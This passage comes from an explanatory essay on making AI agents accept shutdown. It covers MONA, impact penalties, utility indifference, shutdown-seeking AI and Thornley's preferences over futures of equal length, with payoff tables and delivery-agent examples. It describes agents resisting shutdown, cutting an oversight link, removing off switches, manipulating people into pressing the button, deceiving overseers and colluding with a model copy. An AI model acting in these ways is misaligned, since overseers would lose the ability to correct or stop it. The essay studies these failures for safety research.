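Farquhar and colleagues found that cheating returned if the overseer's approval depended on results. In the loan setting, they based approval on what a fixed copy of the model would decide next, and the agent learned to pass nationality to the copy. MONA does not prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing a program that lists the expected answers. It also does not stop an agent from misleading its overseer, or from cheating because of a tendency it acquired elsewhere.

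The drawback is that an agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. The paper's example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players and later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA on early 2025 systems and recommended better monitoring instead. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 took many preparatory steps of the kind MONA is meant to discourage, which weakens the case for waiting to use it.

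### Penalising changes in what the agent can do

Impact penalties discourage actions that change the world more than necessary. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) motivates them with the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward. Correcting the reward afterwards does not repair the equipment. The paper's method, attainable utility preservation, penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals.

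*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets out the method formally. In simplified notation, the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / SCALE(s).

R is the main reward for action *a* in state *s*, and Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at the *i*th additional goal after that action. The baseline action a₀ is typically to do nothing. SCALE normalises the change, and a higher λ makes the agent more cautious.

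Suppose the delivery agent has one additional goal, reaching the far side of the city. It could achieve this half the time with the dispatcher watching, and always if it cut the link. The increase equals its original ability, so the penalty is λ. Cutting the link gains the agent two parcels, so it leaves the link alone if λ is above 2.

The formula penalises increases in ability as well as decreases, so it directly discourages an agent from gaining power. Turner and colleagues found that it led to cautious but effective behaviour even when the additional goals were randomly generated, so designers need not know which abilities matter. But if λ were too high, the formula would also discourage useful preparation, such as charging a battery. It also leaves much of the decision-theoretic concern unresolved, because injuring a pedestrian may not change what the agent can do, in which case the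 formula would not penalise it.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) are sceptical of penalties in general. They argue that an agent that still gains from deceiving its programmers will look for forms of deception the penalty doesn't cover, so they would rather remove the incentive to deceive.

### Making an agent indifferent to shutdown

One way to build agents that accept shutdown is to make them indifferent to it, an idea that goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). Armstrong imagines a guard who will blow up an AI system at the first sign of betrayal. The threat doesn't make the system safe, because the system can plan to seize the detonator first. If it did not care whether the explosion happened, it would have no reason to do so.

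Soares and colleagues studied this idea with a shutdown button. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor causes a press, builds other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise does its normal work. Their agent acts, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. It gets its normal utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed payoff for shutting down if somebody does.

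The size of that payoff matters. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 and there is a 50 per cent chance that the shutdown button will be pressed. The agent can give up 1 unit of work to lower that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent.

| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
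| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 14.4 |

If the agent's payoff for being shut down is too low, it tries to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If the payoff is too high, it tries to get people to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent always does these things when it can. In this simple model, they avoid both problems by making the payoff equal to the most the agent could get from its normal work.

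The agent in the middle row leaves the button alone only because interfering would reduce the value of its work. It does not want to keep the button working. If removing the button freed some space and made the work worth 11 instead of 10, the agent would remove it. Raising the shutdown payoff to 11 would not prevent this, because leaving the button in place would then be worth only 10.5. An indifferent agent might also build a helper with no button if such a helper were slightly more efficient. Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore lists wanting to preserve the switch as a separate requirement.

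Designers also have to set the payoff accurately. In the example, it must lie between 7.75 and 10.25, and easier ways of interfering would narrow this range. Soares and colleagues assume that designers can define safe shutdown, though they admit this is unrealistic. They concluded that nobody had yet shown how to meet all their requirements.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, go further and propose building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a system would have no reason to protect itself, and if it developed a dangerous new ability, people might discover this when it used the ability to shut itself down. The obvious danger, listed in the last row of the table, is that the system will manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this.

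### Preferences only between futures of equal length

Thornley argued that agents can leave some options unranked without wasting resources, and has proposed using these gaps in their preferences to make agents accept shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* explains that such an agent has preferences only between histories of the same length. For example, a delivery agent would prefer delivering 5 parcels by noon to 4 by noon, and 8 by evening to 7 by evening, but would have no preference between any number by noon and any number by evening.

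Thornley adds conditions under which the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose it has these two options:

| Option | Parcels if shut down at noon | Parcels if it runs until evening | Chance of shutdown at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the link alone | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| Cut the link | 3 | 7 | 1% |

An ordinary maximiser cuts the link because it expects 6.96 parcels if it does and 6 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent leaves the link alone because cutting it loses a parcel whatever the length of the shift, and the agent gives no weight to the lower chance of shutdown. An unfinished task was one cause of resistance in the shutdown experiments, and this indifference would remove that cause too.

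The design makes an agent worse at planning for a shutdown it can foresee. Suppose plan A delivers 6 parcels if the agent is shut down at noon and 7 if it is shut down in the evening, while plan B delivers 2 or 12. An agent that gives the two shutdown times equal weight chooses B, even if it will almost certainly be shut down at noon. If the chance of a noon shutdown is 99 per cent, B delivers an average of 2.1 parcels and A delivers 6.01.

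*Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports 2026 tests in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grids where pressing a button changed the game's length. Their reward function gave a smaller reward for a length the agent had already chosen. For example, if the full reward for a game were 1 and each repetition cut it by a tenth, two long games would total 1.9, while a long and a short one would total 2. The agents learned to choose the different lengths about equally often and to perform almost as well as possible within each.

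This shows that training can produce the intended pattern, at least in a very simple world. But an agent that picks a long or short game with equal probability will still, half the time, press the button that delays shutdown if doing so has no drawback. The proposal protects people only when resisting shutdown has some drawback for the agent. Like an indifferent agent, Thornley's agent has no reason to repair a broken off switch, and it would remove a working one if that helped it deliver more parcels in a shift of any given length.

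More fundamentally, the gaps might not last. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such agents have a reason to complete their preferences. If they are right, the agent might come to rank long futures against short ones and start resisting shutdown, though Petersen's rule would let it keep some gaps. *The Veto Variable* argues that agents with settled goals gain from weakening human control, but accepts that its argument does not cover agents of Thornley's kind.

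For language-model agents, designers would also have to decide what counts as the end of a history, because an agent might accept the shutdown of one copy while another carried on its work. The agent could still gather resources or deceive people within a history of fixed length if that helped with its task, so the proposal directly addresses only one of Bostrom's subgoals.

Thornley's design may even weaken one protection against flawed metrics. In the original delivery example, the agent drove carefully because the dispatcher might stop it. Suppose the dispatcher stops the van by shutting the agent down. A fast van delivers 3 parcels if it is stopped and 11 if it is not, while a careful van delivers 2 and 8. Driving fast delivers more parcels in both cases, so the threat of shutdown does not deter Thornley's agent. The agent will let the dispatcher stop the van, but the dispatcher has to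 notice the danger in time.
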